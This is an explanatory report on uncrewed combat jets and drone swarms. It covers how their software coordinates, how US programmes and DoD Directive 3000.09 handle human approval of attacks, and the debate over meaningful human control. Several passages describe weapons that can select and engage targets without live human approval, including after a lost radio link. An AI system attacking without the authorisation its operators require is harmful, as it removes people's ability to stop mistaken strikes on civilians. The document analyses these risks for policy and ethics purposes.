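# Human control and certification of collaborative combat aircraft and drone swarms

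## What are collaborative combat aircraft and drone swarms?

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed combat jet that works with crewed aircraft and turns a human's broad orders into its own manoeuvres. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that no person directs each one. Armed forces want both because the software lets one person put more aircraft into a fight than that person could pilot. Crewed fighters are expensive and slow to build, which limits how many aircraft Western air forces can bring to a battle (FlightGlobal, 2026).

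Software now makes some decisions that a pilot used to make, including some that are close to the decision to kill someone. The dispute over human control is about which of these decisions software should be allowed to make. Certification raises the separate problem of how to know beforehand that the software will make them safely.

A CCA differs from remotely piloted drones of the past two decades such as the MQ-9 Reaper, whose crew flies it from a ground station over a satellite link. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* briefing describes CCAs as "battle managed" in teams rather than "flown". Maintenance crews launch a CCA, command centres track it, air traffic controllers or its own software handle it near the airfield, and the crews of one or more other aircraft give it tactical orders.

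Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen commands the Air Force unit that develops tactics for CCA. On the Air & Space Forces Association panel *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), he said he expected that dozens of people might deal with a single aircraft in a day. "The operator" of a CCA is therefore often shorthand for a chain of people.

The drones in a swarm react to one another, so a large number of drones is not necessarily a swarm. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but the typical attack drone in that war has had its own pilot watching its camera. Hundreds of aircraft move in formation in a drone light show, but they are not a swarm because a computer has written every path in advance and no drone reacts to its neighbours. A rough test for a swarm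 is to remove one drone and see whether the others change what they do.

CCA can also meet that test. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that CCA had flown as a multi-aircraft formation for the first time, using one company's software. The two categories overlap, and a group of CCA raises some of the same problems as a swarm of small drones.

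### How a group coordinates

Under central coordination, one computer on the ground or aboard an aircraft collects every drone's position and sensor reports, works out a plan and sends each drone its task. This produces the best plans because the computer has data from every drone, but an enemy can disrupt the coordination by destroying that one computer or jamming its radio links.

In leader-follower coordination, one drone navigates and the rest hold set positions relative to it, which requires less radio traffic. The group needs a rule for choosing a new leader if the first one crashes, and the other drones will follow a leader that goes to the wrong place.

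In a decentralised swarm, each drone runs its own copy of the software and acts on its own sensor data and messages from nearby drones. No drone holds the whole plan. A common way to divide the work is an auction, in which each drone bids the effort a task would require of it and the lowest bidder takes the task.

A small example shows the difference. Two trucks are 5 km apart on a straight road. Drone A hovers between them, 2 km from truck 1 and 3 km from truck 2. Drone B is beyond truck 1, 3 km from it and 8 km from truck 2. A central computer compares the two possible plans. Sending A to truck 1 and B to truck 2 takes 2 + 8 = 10 km of flying, while sending A to truck 2 and B to truck 1 takes 3 + 3 = 6 km, so the computer picks the second plan.

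A simple auction does worse. A bids 2 km for truck 1, B bids 3 km, A wins, and B gets the 8 km trip. More elaborate auctions can find the 6 km plan, but they need more messages. If jamming cuts the radio link between the drones and each heads for its nearest truck, both fly to truck 1 and truck 2 gets away. Neither program contains an instruction to attack one truck twice and ignore the other. Engineers call this emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that arises from interactions and that nobody can deduce from one member's program alone.

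Real systems mix these methods. A central computer might divide the territory between groups, for instance, while each group arranges its own search.

### Flight autonomy, mission autonomy and the interface between them

The US Air Force divides a CCA's software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy flies the aircraft safely, handling take-off, stability, navigation and landing. Mission autonomy determines how to carry out a combat task. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, told the Air & Space Forces Association panel that mission autonomy provides what the pilot generally contributes in combat. Jensen's unit treats it much like a student pilot, requiring it to show that it can stay in its assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft before it moves on to harder tasks.

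Under the scheme in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, and a separate provider can supply the mission autonomy. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard, defines how the two programs connect. When a person orders a take-off, the mission autonomy passes the instruction across this interface and the flight autonomy flies the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. Any mission software that follows the standard should in principle work with any aircraft that follows it, so the Air Force could change its software supplier without changing its aircraft.

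The best public evidence that one aircraft can run different mission software comes from a flight on 24 February 2026. Anduril's YFQ-44A (the Y marks a prototype) flew under Shield AI's Hivemind, then switched in the air to Anduril's own program, Lattice.

The evidence that one program could run on two types of CCA was weaker at that point. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* announced that the architecture worked across airframes and vendors, but it described Hivemind flying Anduril's jet and a rival program, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, flying General Atomics' YFQ-42A. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Hivemind flew the General Atomics CCA in simulation. Hivemind had also flown a real MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone.

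Estimates of how fast software can be moved vary with what they measure. The U.S. Air Force's official page for the standard, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, says software can be swapped between platforms in hours instead of months. Bradley said integrating Hivemind with a new aircraft takes weeks. Taylor (2025), *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, cites an Air Force colonel who said that replacing the operator's display and controls in a laboratory once took four months and now takes under five hours. All three figures come from people with a stake in the scheme.

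The promise that matters most for certification is about airworthiness, the official finding that an aircraft can fly with acceptable risk in a stated configuration and for a stated use. The 2025 slides said that A-GRA "minimizes" the effect of new software on airworthiness. The U.S. Air Force's later *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* described rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". That stronger claim holds only if no request from the mission software can put the aircraft in a situation that its flight software handles badly.

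### A fighter pilot orders an intercept

Suppose an F-22 pilot on patrol commands one armed CCA. Based on officers' public descriptions, an intercept would go roughly like this.

1. Before take-off, people plan the mission. They decide where the CCA may fly, where it will meet the F-22 and what constraints apply.
2. A person orders the launch. Software flies the jet to the meeting point, possibly from a different base than the F-22's.
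3. The CCA's sensors pick up an unknown aircraft, and software sends the data to the F-22. The pilot, with whatever other information is to hand, decides whether the aircraft is hostile.
4. The pilot orders an intercept on a tablet. A data link carries the order to the mission autonomy, which reports back so that the pilot can check that it is doing what was meant.
5. Mission autonomy decides on the route, the speed and the position from which to attack. Flight autonomy works the engine and control surfaces. The pilot can watch and change the order.
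6. The CCA reports that it is in a position to shoot. The pilot decides whether it fires.
7. Software releases the missile. An AIM-120, the missile that both American CCA types have fired in tests, homes on its target with its own radar in the last part of its flight, just as it does when a crewed fighter launches it.

Parts of this have already happened. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to an Anduril CCA, whose software interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Step 6 is Air Force policy. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator decides whether to release a weapon.

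An arrangement like this keeps a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve before the system attacks. Under US policy, the CCA in this example would be a semi-autonomous weapon system because, once activated, it engages only a target that an operator has selected.

However, the wording of the order affects how much is left to software. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes a US Navy demonstration in December 2025 in which a simulated F/A-18 fighter directed two real drones to defend patrol areas, and the drones responded when simulated enemy aircraft moved in. Unlike an order to intercept a specific aircraft, an order to defend an area leaves software to work out which intruder to turn towards and when. If the drones also had permission to fire, software would choose the target too.

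Orders may get broader. Helfrich said that pilots who first tried the CCA controls wanted to see and command every detail. After watching the software perform hundreds of times in simulation, they asked for less information and preferred to give it "plays", a sports term for set moves that a team already knows.

### An operator sends a swarm to find and attack vehicles

Suppose an operator has twenty small drones, some of them armed, and orders to destroy armoured vehicles in a 4 km by 5 km block of farmland. Before launch, people set the engagement limits, which are the bounds on the area, duration, target types and number of attacks. Here they choose that block, forty minutes, tracked military vehicles only and at most six attacks.

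After launch, software divides the block into twenty cells and gives each drone one square kilometre. When one drone's motor fails, its neighbours split its cell between them. Another drone's image-recognition program marks a shape under some trees as a probable tank. The swarm sends a second drone to look from the other side. The second view matches the first, and an auction picks the armed drone that can get there soonest, all without any human decision since the launch.

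In designs that keep the operator in the loop, the picture and location then appear on a screen, and the armed drone waits for approval.

With a human on the loop, the system may attack unless a supervising person stops it. The screen might show the intended target and a countdown, and the drone attacks if the operator does nothing before the countdown ends. The attack goes ahead whether the operator agreed with it, was distracted, or did not understand the situation.

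With a human out of the loop, people make all their decisions before launch. The drones then attack whatever they classify as a target within the limits, and nobody can approve or cancel an attack.

US policy counts the last two designs as autonomous weapon systems, even if an operator can cancel the engagement, because the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

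A swarm can also move from one control arrangement to another in mid-flight. If jamming cuts communication between the drones and their operator, known as a lost link, drones that need approval for each attack will hold their fire, but drones that need only the absence of a veto may carry on without human supervision, even if their designers described the system as "on the loop". The rule for a lost link can therefore matter more than how the system is labeled.

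Human behaviour can also make the label "human in the loop" meaningless, even when communications work. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* cites a series of friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that keeps a human in the loop. It attributes them to excessive trust in the system, which made the Patriot a fully autonomous weapon in practice. A swarm would add time pressure, since an operator would have only ten seconds for each vehicle if the swarm found six within one minute.

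### Where the programmes stand in December 2026

The U.S. Air Force has the best-documented programme. In June 2026 it awarded production contracts for its first batch of CCA, Increment 1, to General Atomics (FQ-42 Vengeance) and Anduril (FQ-44 Fury). The service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a goal of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. Stassis reported a further goal of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, which would mean adding up to 350 in roughly two years.

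The funding for these goals is less settled. Military Times noted that the Air Force would not disclose the value of the contracts or how many of each aircraft it had ordered. The Air Force's fiscal 2027 budget request, the first to seek money to buy CCA as well as develop them, contains $996.5 million plus $150 million for advance purchases, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). General Atomics was still building its jets with its own funds "as the government's funding plans mature", according to its 30 November release, *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026). Both types were due to take part in an Air Force exercise, Emerald Flag, in December.

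The Air Force is buying the mission software, which will fly the aircraft in combat, separately from the aircraft themselves. Six companies are in a six-year contract pool: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI won funding for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027, about a year after putting the aircraft into production. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its aircrews a combat capability that matches their needs and feedback.

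Other American efforts are less advanced. Rogoway (2026) reported in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* that the company's rival jet has made its first flight. The US Navy asked four companies for carrier-based concepts in 2025 and has set no date for bringing one into service, according to UA.News' *US Navy may pair drones with F-35C fighters*.

An Autonomous Warfare Command may take over part of this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for it on 30 September 2026, as a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November that sets out the timetable, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach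 initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not come.

Several other countries have similar aircraft. Boeing's Australian subsidiary worked with the Royal Australian Air Force to develop the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which first flew in 2021. The Turkish company Baykar first flew its Kızılelma uncrewed fighter in 2022. In 2025, Airbus announced that it would put its own mission system on the American-built Valkyrie drone for the German air force, and the German company Helsing presented its own design, the CA-1 Europa. China displayed several types of uncrewed combat jet at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but it has published little about how their software works or what a human operator has to approve.

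## What does human control mean when a group of machines attacks?

States broadly agree that people should have some part in the use of every weapon, but they have no shared understanding of what that part is, according to *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. In the farmland mission from the previous section, an operator sends twenty drones over a block of 4 km by 5 km for forty minutes, with permission to attack at most six tracked military vehicles. Some people would want the operator to approve each attack, while others would accept a careful order before launch and no further approval.

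### Approving every attack

The simplest standard is a human in the loop, who must approve each attack. Compliance is easy to check afterwards, because the log should contain an approval for each one.

But the operator decides less than the rule suggests. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an arrangement in which a person picks the target and authorises the whole swarm to engage it, and software then chooses which drone attacks, based on factors such as distance and payload. The software's choice matters a lot if some warheads are much larger than others and the tank is beside a farmhouse, but hardly at all if every drone carries the same warhead.

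The operator also judges only what the software sends. If the picture shows a tank but crops out the people next to it, the operator approves the attack without knowing they are there. A similar problem exists in human organisations, where an analyst who nominates one target and leaves out others has already narrowed the commander's choice.

Approval can also involve very little thought. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American statement to a UN expert group that an operator who reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". This argument suits the United States, whose policy doesn't require approval of each attack, but the Patriot incidents suggest that it is right about reflexive approval.

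### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 and called for such control over individual attacks. The group included the word "meaningful" to exclude cases where a person presses a fire button on a computer's prompt without understanding the situation, which it did not consider real control of the weapon.

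Later writers tried to define the word. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes four common elements from earlier reviews by Ekelhof and by Amanda Eklund. The operator needs training and clear information about the weapon and its surroundings. There must be a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The weapon must behave predictably and reliably. A working system of accountability must cover it from design to disposal.

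The farmland mission can meet all four elements if the drones wait for approval and the operator has time to look. The design with a countdown meets the second element only if the countdown is long enough. A swarm that nobody can call back does not meet it, however narrow its limits, unless setting those limits counts as the intervention. Supporters of meaningful human control disagree on whether it does.

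Scholars also disagree about what "human control" describes. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) found that they use the term for a person's position in, on or out of the loop, for the stages of targeting at which people can intervene, for a legal device that keeps humans responsible, and for a design principle. Two people who both support human control can therefore disagree about whether a particular swarm is under it.

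In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined human control more exactly, using two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "tracing" condition requires that its actions can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does.

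One way to test tracking is to change a fact that would change the commander's mind and see whether the swarm's behaviour also changes. Suppose the commander wants the tanks destroyed because they threaten friendly troops, but one crew has climbed out and raised a white flag. The commander would call off the attack, but software that recognises only the shape of a tank would go ahead, so tracking fails even though the target is within every limit. An approval button would prevent the attack only if the operator's image were sharp enough to show the flag.

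Tracing is awkward for a swarm because different people understand different parts of it. An engineer who understands the auction that assigns drones to targets has never heard of this farm, while the operator who knows the farm may not know why the auction assigned one drone rather than another. If the standard requires one person who understands enough of both, that person has to be trained before the mission.

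Longo (2026) defends the idea in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, which comes from research on swarms for soldiers and rescue services. He argues that a human in the loop is not enough, and that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does. Although he focuses on disaster response, his warning that organisations tend to turn principles into logs and sign-offs applies directly to attacks by groups of machines. Such records can show control on paper while the operator has no practical chance to object.

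### Appropriate judgment and meaningful command

The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the United States avoids the word "control" because it may suggest a tool that needs constant human input. A person can exercise judgment much earlier, when designing the weapon or deciding how to use it.

In the farmland mission, that means the judgment behind the four limits. A commander who has this morning's photographs and knows that the farmers have left has exercised a good deal of judgment, while one who copied the limits from last week's mission has exercised almost none, even though the drones might fly the same way. A strength of the standard is that it covers the quality of the decision. But "appropriate" sets no threshold, so an outsider can't tell by examining the weapon whether anyone has met the standard.

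The policy kept some direct control. Firlej and Taeihagh note that the 2012 version, since replaced, also required a weapon to stop or request more input if it could not complete an engagement as its operator intended.

"Meaningful human command" goes further, with people exercising authority mainly through orders given beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) borrows from medicine, where patients can record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Her military equivalent is an "advance control directive". A commander, lawyers and technical experts work through scenarios in simulation, slowing down fast events so people can follow each decision. They then write down what the machines may do, what they may not do, and what should trigger a change of plan.

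For the farmland mission, the team might simulate the swarm hundreds of times, with refugees on the road in one run and a broken radio link in another. The directive would be worth much more than four numbers typed into a menu. Devitt says autonomous weapons need such a directive if their use is justified at all, but she does not claim that it is. She also holds that people are responsible only for outcomes they could reasonably foresee, and concedes that a directive may not fully explain emergent behaviour. Together, these points are a serious problem for swarms, because no one may be responsible for harm caused by emergent behaviour that people could not reasonably foresee.

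Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. They illustrate it with a fictional robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed and to report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle asks for permission, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards.

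The paper treats this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. An attack is different because nobody can usefully approve it afterwards. If the farmland swarm loses its link after six attacks and finds a seventh tank, the same reasoning about the commander's wider purpose would let it fire again. A directive for a weapon must therefore separate instructions that the software may depart from and limits that it may never exceed. Where the directive requires the software to ask before acting, it must also forbid the action when nobody can answer.

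### Each drone, each attack, the group or the mission

The standards also differ in what the person is supposed to control. Controlling each drone is mostly impractical, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider it impossible and counterproductive for a swarm. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones released from an aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for every drone. The drones worked out their paths in flight, so no such plans existed, and the planners had to learn to reserve a box of airspace instead.

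Requiring human control over each attack ties a person's decision closely to the harm it causes, but the effect depends on what counts as one attack. In the farmland mission, an attack could be one drone hitting one tank or the whole effort against a tank company. Under the broader definition, one approval covers six explosions, and Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks becomes much weaker.

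Ekelhof and Persi Paoli conclude that as the number of drones grows, control has to shift to the swarm as a whole. Verbruggen objects that physically there are only individual drones to command. An operator can switch the drones to another program, alter settings such as their spacing, steer one drone that others react to, or place virtual markers that attract or repel them. In every case, the group's behaviour follows indirectly from how the drones respond. Orders can backfire. If a swarm has partly broken up, for example, repeated orders to regroup can scatter it further, and the operator would do better to wait.

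Designers can make the group easier to command by giving every drone a library of set behaviours. The operator picks "search" or "hold the perimeter", and the drones carry out a behaviour that people have seen before. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think this makes a swarm more predictable than one that is given a general goal and works out how to meet it, but less able to cope with situations that nobody programmed it for. Verbruggen adds that a set behaviour reflects the intentions of its designers rather than those of the operator who selects it.

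The remaining place for human control is the mission as a whole. Ekelhof has long argued that the debate pays too much attention to the final decision to attack. Long before launch, people choose objectives, gather intelligence, develop targets, select weapons and set restrictions. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that splits this chain into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. In the farmland mission, the analyst who reported that the farmers had left may have affected civilian safety more than the person watching the screen.

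This describes armed forces accurately, and it is a good reason not to make one operator responsible for everything. But it doesn't show that human control exists in a given case. If the analyst assumed that the drones could recognise civilians, and the operator assumed that there were none, each did a small part of the job but nobody checked whether the attack would put civilians at risk.

### Can limits control an attack that nobody approved?

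The case for limits starts from the fact that a commander doesn't always need to know which target a weapon will hit. Suppose every tracked military vehicle in a field is an enemy tank, and destroying any of them would endanger no civilians. The commander has already accepted the destruction of whichever tank the software picks. Similarly, artillery officers fire at a group of guns without knowing which shell will hit which gun.

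Weapons already in use give this some support. *Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, discusses systems that fire at incoming munitions. Their users know roughly where force will occur, which makes its effects easier to judge. The users are also on site and can switch the system off. The target profile is simple because few other things look like a shell in flight.

The objection is that a commander cannot foresee which targets the swarm will attack or how its drones will divide them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli accept that limits on when and where a swarm operates may not directly influence what it does within those limits. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* also reports the concern that contact between several swarms raises the risk of unpredictable events and escalation.

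The objection doesn't defeat the argument in the field of tanks, where the choice makes no moral difference, but it does when the rightness of one attack depends on another. If two tanks stand on the only road out of a village, destroying either one leaves room to pass, but destroying both traps the villagers. If a radio failure stops the drones from sharing information, a second drone may hit a burning tank just as medics reach the crew. In both cases, every strike is within the limits, and the commander might have accepted each on its own but never considered the combination.

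Limits also have to be enforceable, and some are easier to enforce than others. Each drone can enforce a time limit with an onboard clock. An area limit is nearly as simple, provided that the drone knows where it is. A limit of six attacks is harder to enforce across twenty drones, because they have to keep a shared count and jamming may prevent that. Loading only six warheads is safer. A restriction to tracked military vehicles holds only if the image-recognition software identifies every target correctly, which it may not.

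It also matters who writes the limits. Verbruggen contrasts two American air-defence systems. Commanders of the naval Aegis system write rules for each new mission, while Patriot operators choose from modes that others programmed in advance. A swarm whose operator picks "small area" or "large area" from a menu would be closer to Patriot.

### One swarm with two sets of limits

With the same twenty drones, six warheads and target type, a commander could allow attacks within one square kilometre for ten minutes or within a hundred square kilometres for six hours.

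Before the short mission, a reconnaissance drone films the square. The footage shows three tanks, a barn and an empty farmhouse, and the commander moves the boundary to exclude the house. Each tank will either be destroyed or not, so there are eight possible results, and the commander can consider each one. The commander does not know the order of attack or which drone will attack each tank, but neither is likely to change the decision.

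The commander can still be wrong. A car at 30 km/h covers 5 km in ten minutes, so someone who was far from the field at launch can drive into it. A crew can surrender, or the barn may contain a tracked digger that the machines could mistake for a target. But the commander can list these risks, post someone to watch the road and, while the link works, cancel the attack if anything changes.

The large area contains villages, main roads and perhaps forty enemy vehicles. The commander doesn't know where most of the vehicles are, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose six from forty. By the final hour, the photographs are more than five hours old. Refugees may have come down the road, friendly troops may have advanced, and it may be dark.

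Mistakes also add up. Suppose the software misidentifies one in every thousand civilian vehicles it inspects as a tank. This rate and the vehicle counts in the table are invented, but they show how the same software can be tolerable in one mission and dangerous in the other.

| | 1 km² for 10 minutes | 100 km² for 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Area per drone | 0.05 km² | 5 km² |
| Distance a car at 30 km/h can cover during the mission | 5 km | 180 km |
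| Civilian vehicles inspected (assumed) | 2 | 3,000 |
| Chance of at least one false identification | 0.2% | 95% |

The calculation treats the errors as independent, so it overstates the benefit of sending a second drone to check. All twenty drones run the same recognition software, so if one mistakes a combine harvester for a target, the next may well do the same. The cap of six attacks limits the number of mistaken attacks, but doesn't make any given attack less likely to be a mistake.

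In the short mission, the commander can judge particular vehicles in a particular place. In the long one, the commander approves a policy of attacking anything the software classifies as a tank across a district for six hours, which hardly seems like control over each attack. The original farmland mission falls between the two, and whether its limits are tight enough depends on what the commander knows about those twenty square kilometres.

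How well a commander can know an area depends on what is in it as well as on its size. A hundred square kilometres of empty sea may be easier to know than one square kilometre of a town on market day. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which early decisions leave more time for moral thought but rest on poorer information about the moment when force is used. They suggest making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping a way to make late changes. For the long mission, a commander could open one small area at a time and check fresh pictures before each. That would bring back much of the lost knowledge, but it would require people and a working radio link for six hours, and a swarm is supposed to reduce the need for both.

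### Is "control" the wrong word?

Hepworth and colleagues think the concept of "control" is holding armed forces back. In their view, control conflicts with autonomy even among humans, since a general who delegates a task to a junior officer does not control how the officer performs it. Constant oversight needs constant communication, which the enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. They find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy a requirement for control. Armed forces already assign responsibility through command, and Hepworth and colleagues would build on that. Some swarm engineers similarly told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that the aim is to command a swarm and let the drones collaborate.

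Defenders of the word "control" reply that few of them hold the version this criticism attacks. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that several people exercise control at different moments, including a commander who sets limits before launch. In their view, people must make the moral decisions, but machines may carry them out, as a guided torpedo does after a crew has chosen a ship. They admit that the boundary between making a decision and carrying it out can blur. A mine that waits for the sound of a certain type of ship has a little more latitude than the torpedo, and a vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has much more. Verbruggen uses "human control" just as broadly, to mean the extent of human influence on a mission's outcome.

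The defenders also have a reason to keep the word "control". A commander can give an excellent order to a machine that misunderstands it, and so exercise command without controlling the result. A junior officer can usually work out what a general would have wanted, and the general has years of evidence about the officer. Hepworth and colleagues accept that trust between human and machine can't be mutual, but they change an earlier author's answer to whether machines can follow a commander's intent from "yes and no" to "yes". They base the change largely on their fictional ambulance scenario, in which the machine does follow that intent.

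Both sides want clear orders, firm limits, training and a person who answers for the result, so much of their disagreement is about wording. They differ on what should happen once the drones have left. Van Diggelen and colleagues want people to keep some ability to adjust the plan during the mission. Hepworth and colleagues would let the mission continue without that ability, provided that the machine stays within behaviour that people have tested and certified. The difference is small in a ten-minute attack on three tanks, but in a six-hour mission over a hundred square kilometres it determines whether anyone can stop the swarm when refugees arrive.

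## What do states and the United Nations require?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to every weapon, but how much control a person must keep over a CCA or a swarm depends mainly on the policy of the country that uses it. The United States has the most detailed public policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version.

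### What the American directive requires

The American directive's central rule is that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be designed to allow appropriate human judgment. Its definition of autonomous weapons includes, but is not limited to, those that an operator can override, so the policy also leaves room for weapons that attack without live supervision.

The 2023 text keeps a more specific supporting rule from 2012. A weapon must stop or get more input if it can't complete an engagement as people intended, including within constraints such as time and area.

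Suppose the farmland swarm loses its link after twenty minutes, with refugees coming down the road. The drones can't ask for input, so they must stop if they can no longer keep to the commander's constraints. If they still can, this rule doesn't require them to stop, even though nobody is watching. The refugees make a difference only if someone anticipated them when setting the constraints and the software can recognise them.

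Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off and a display that shows its status. If the weapon uses AI, there must be a way to disengage or deactivate the system if it behaves in unintended ways. These rules help, but they can't guarantee that an order to stop will get through jamming.

The directive allows some risk of mistakes. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. It does not put a number on "acceptable".

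### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

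At the first review, officials mostly examine the design and plans. They check that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within its commander's constraints, and that its method of selecting targets and its planned use together account for risks to people and things that are not targets. There must also be a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing.

At the second, the service must have demonstrated that the controls, training and tactics let people exercise judgment. Tests must have covered realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A full legal review must be complete, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

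The directive counts any weapon that forces make available for operational use as fielded, whatever its purchasing route. Such a weapon therefore needs the second review even if it is called a prototype.

A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This could matter greatly for CCA, because the Air Force wants to replace mission software quickly and often. Software that flies the same intercept more smoothly probably wouldn't need new reviews, but software that recognises a new class of target probably would. The directive gives no test for how large a difference has to be, so many cases between these two are open to interpretation.

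Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones, also against materiel only;
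- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The 2023 text added the exemption for defending drones. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". A drone in enemy territory is always at risk of attack, so its owners can describe almost any weapon on it as defensive. He also pointed out that enemy tanks count as equipment but generally have people inside. Crewed fighters also count as equipment and have people inside.

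The revision also loosened the exemption for defending bases. An autonomous weapon no longer has to be at the base it protects, and its supervisor can be somewhere else on the network. Breaking Defense concluded that if the network fails and no supervisor is on site, the weapon may still fire. That could save a base when an enemy jams communications just before a missile attack, but it could also leave nobody to stop a mistake like those of the Patriot batteries in 2003.

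The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". A waiver covers only the reviews, so the rule on human judgment still applies, but no panel of senior officials has to check that the weapon follows it. The directive doesn't limit how long a waiver can last or require the Pentagon to announce that it has granted one.

There is little public evidence of how the reviews work in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. When campaigners asked about the history of the process in 2023, the Pentagon said it could not comment on specific weapons.

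At that time CCA were still in the research stage, and Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, said the directive did not cover that stage. That reason for excluding them ended in June 2026, when the Air Force ordered production aircraft. Whether they now need a senior review depends on what their pilots will be able to tell them to do.

### How the directive classifies three orders

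In the first case, an F-22 pilot selects each target for a CCA. The CCA is then a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. Its software may find and identify possible targets, show them to the pilot, rank the ones the pilot has selected, choose when to fire and guide the missile, provided that an operator keeps control over which targets the weapon engages.

The pilot can also select a "specific target group". The Department of Defense gives the examples of a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. If the pilot selects a flight of four bombers, software can decide which bomber to attack first.

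In the second case, the pilot orders the CCA to clear an area of hostile aircraft and gives it permission to fire. The software must work out which aircraft are hostile and choose among them. "Hostile aircraft" is a class of target, and the directive's definition of a target group expressly excludes general classes and even specific models of aircraft. The CCA is therefore an autonomous weapon and needs both reviews, even if the pilot can watch it and cancel any attack.

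Small changes to the order can change the classification. If the CCA finds the intruders but waits for the pilot to select each one, it is semi-autonomous. CCA would fall into this category under the Air Force's stated policy that a human decides on every weapon release. If the order is to protect a crewed tanker from incoming missiles under a pilot's supervision, the CCA is autonomous but exempt. An order to protect other drones nearby could also be exempt, though a broad reading of "protect" might make it similar to an order to clear the area.

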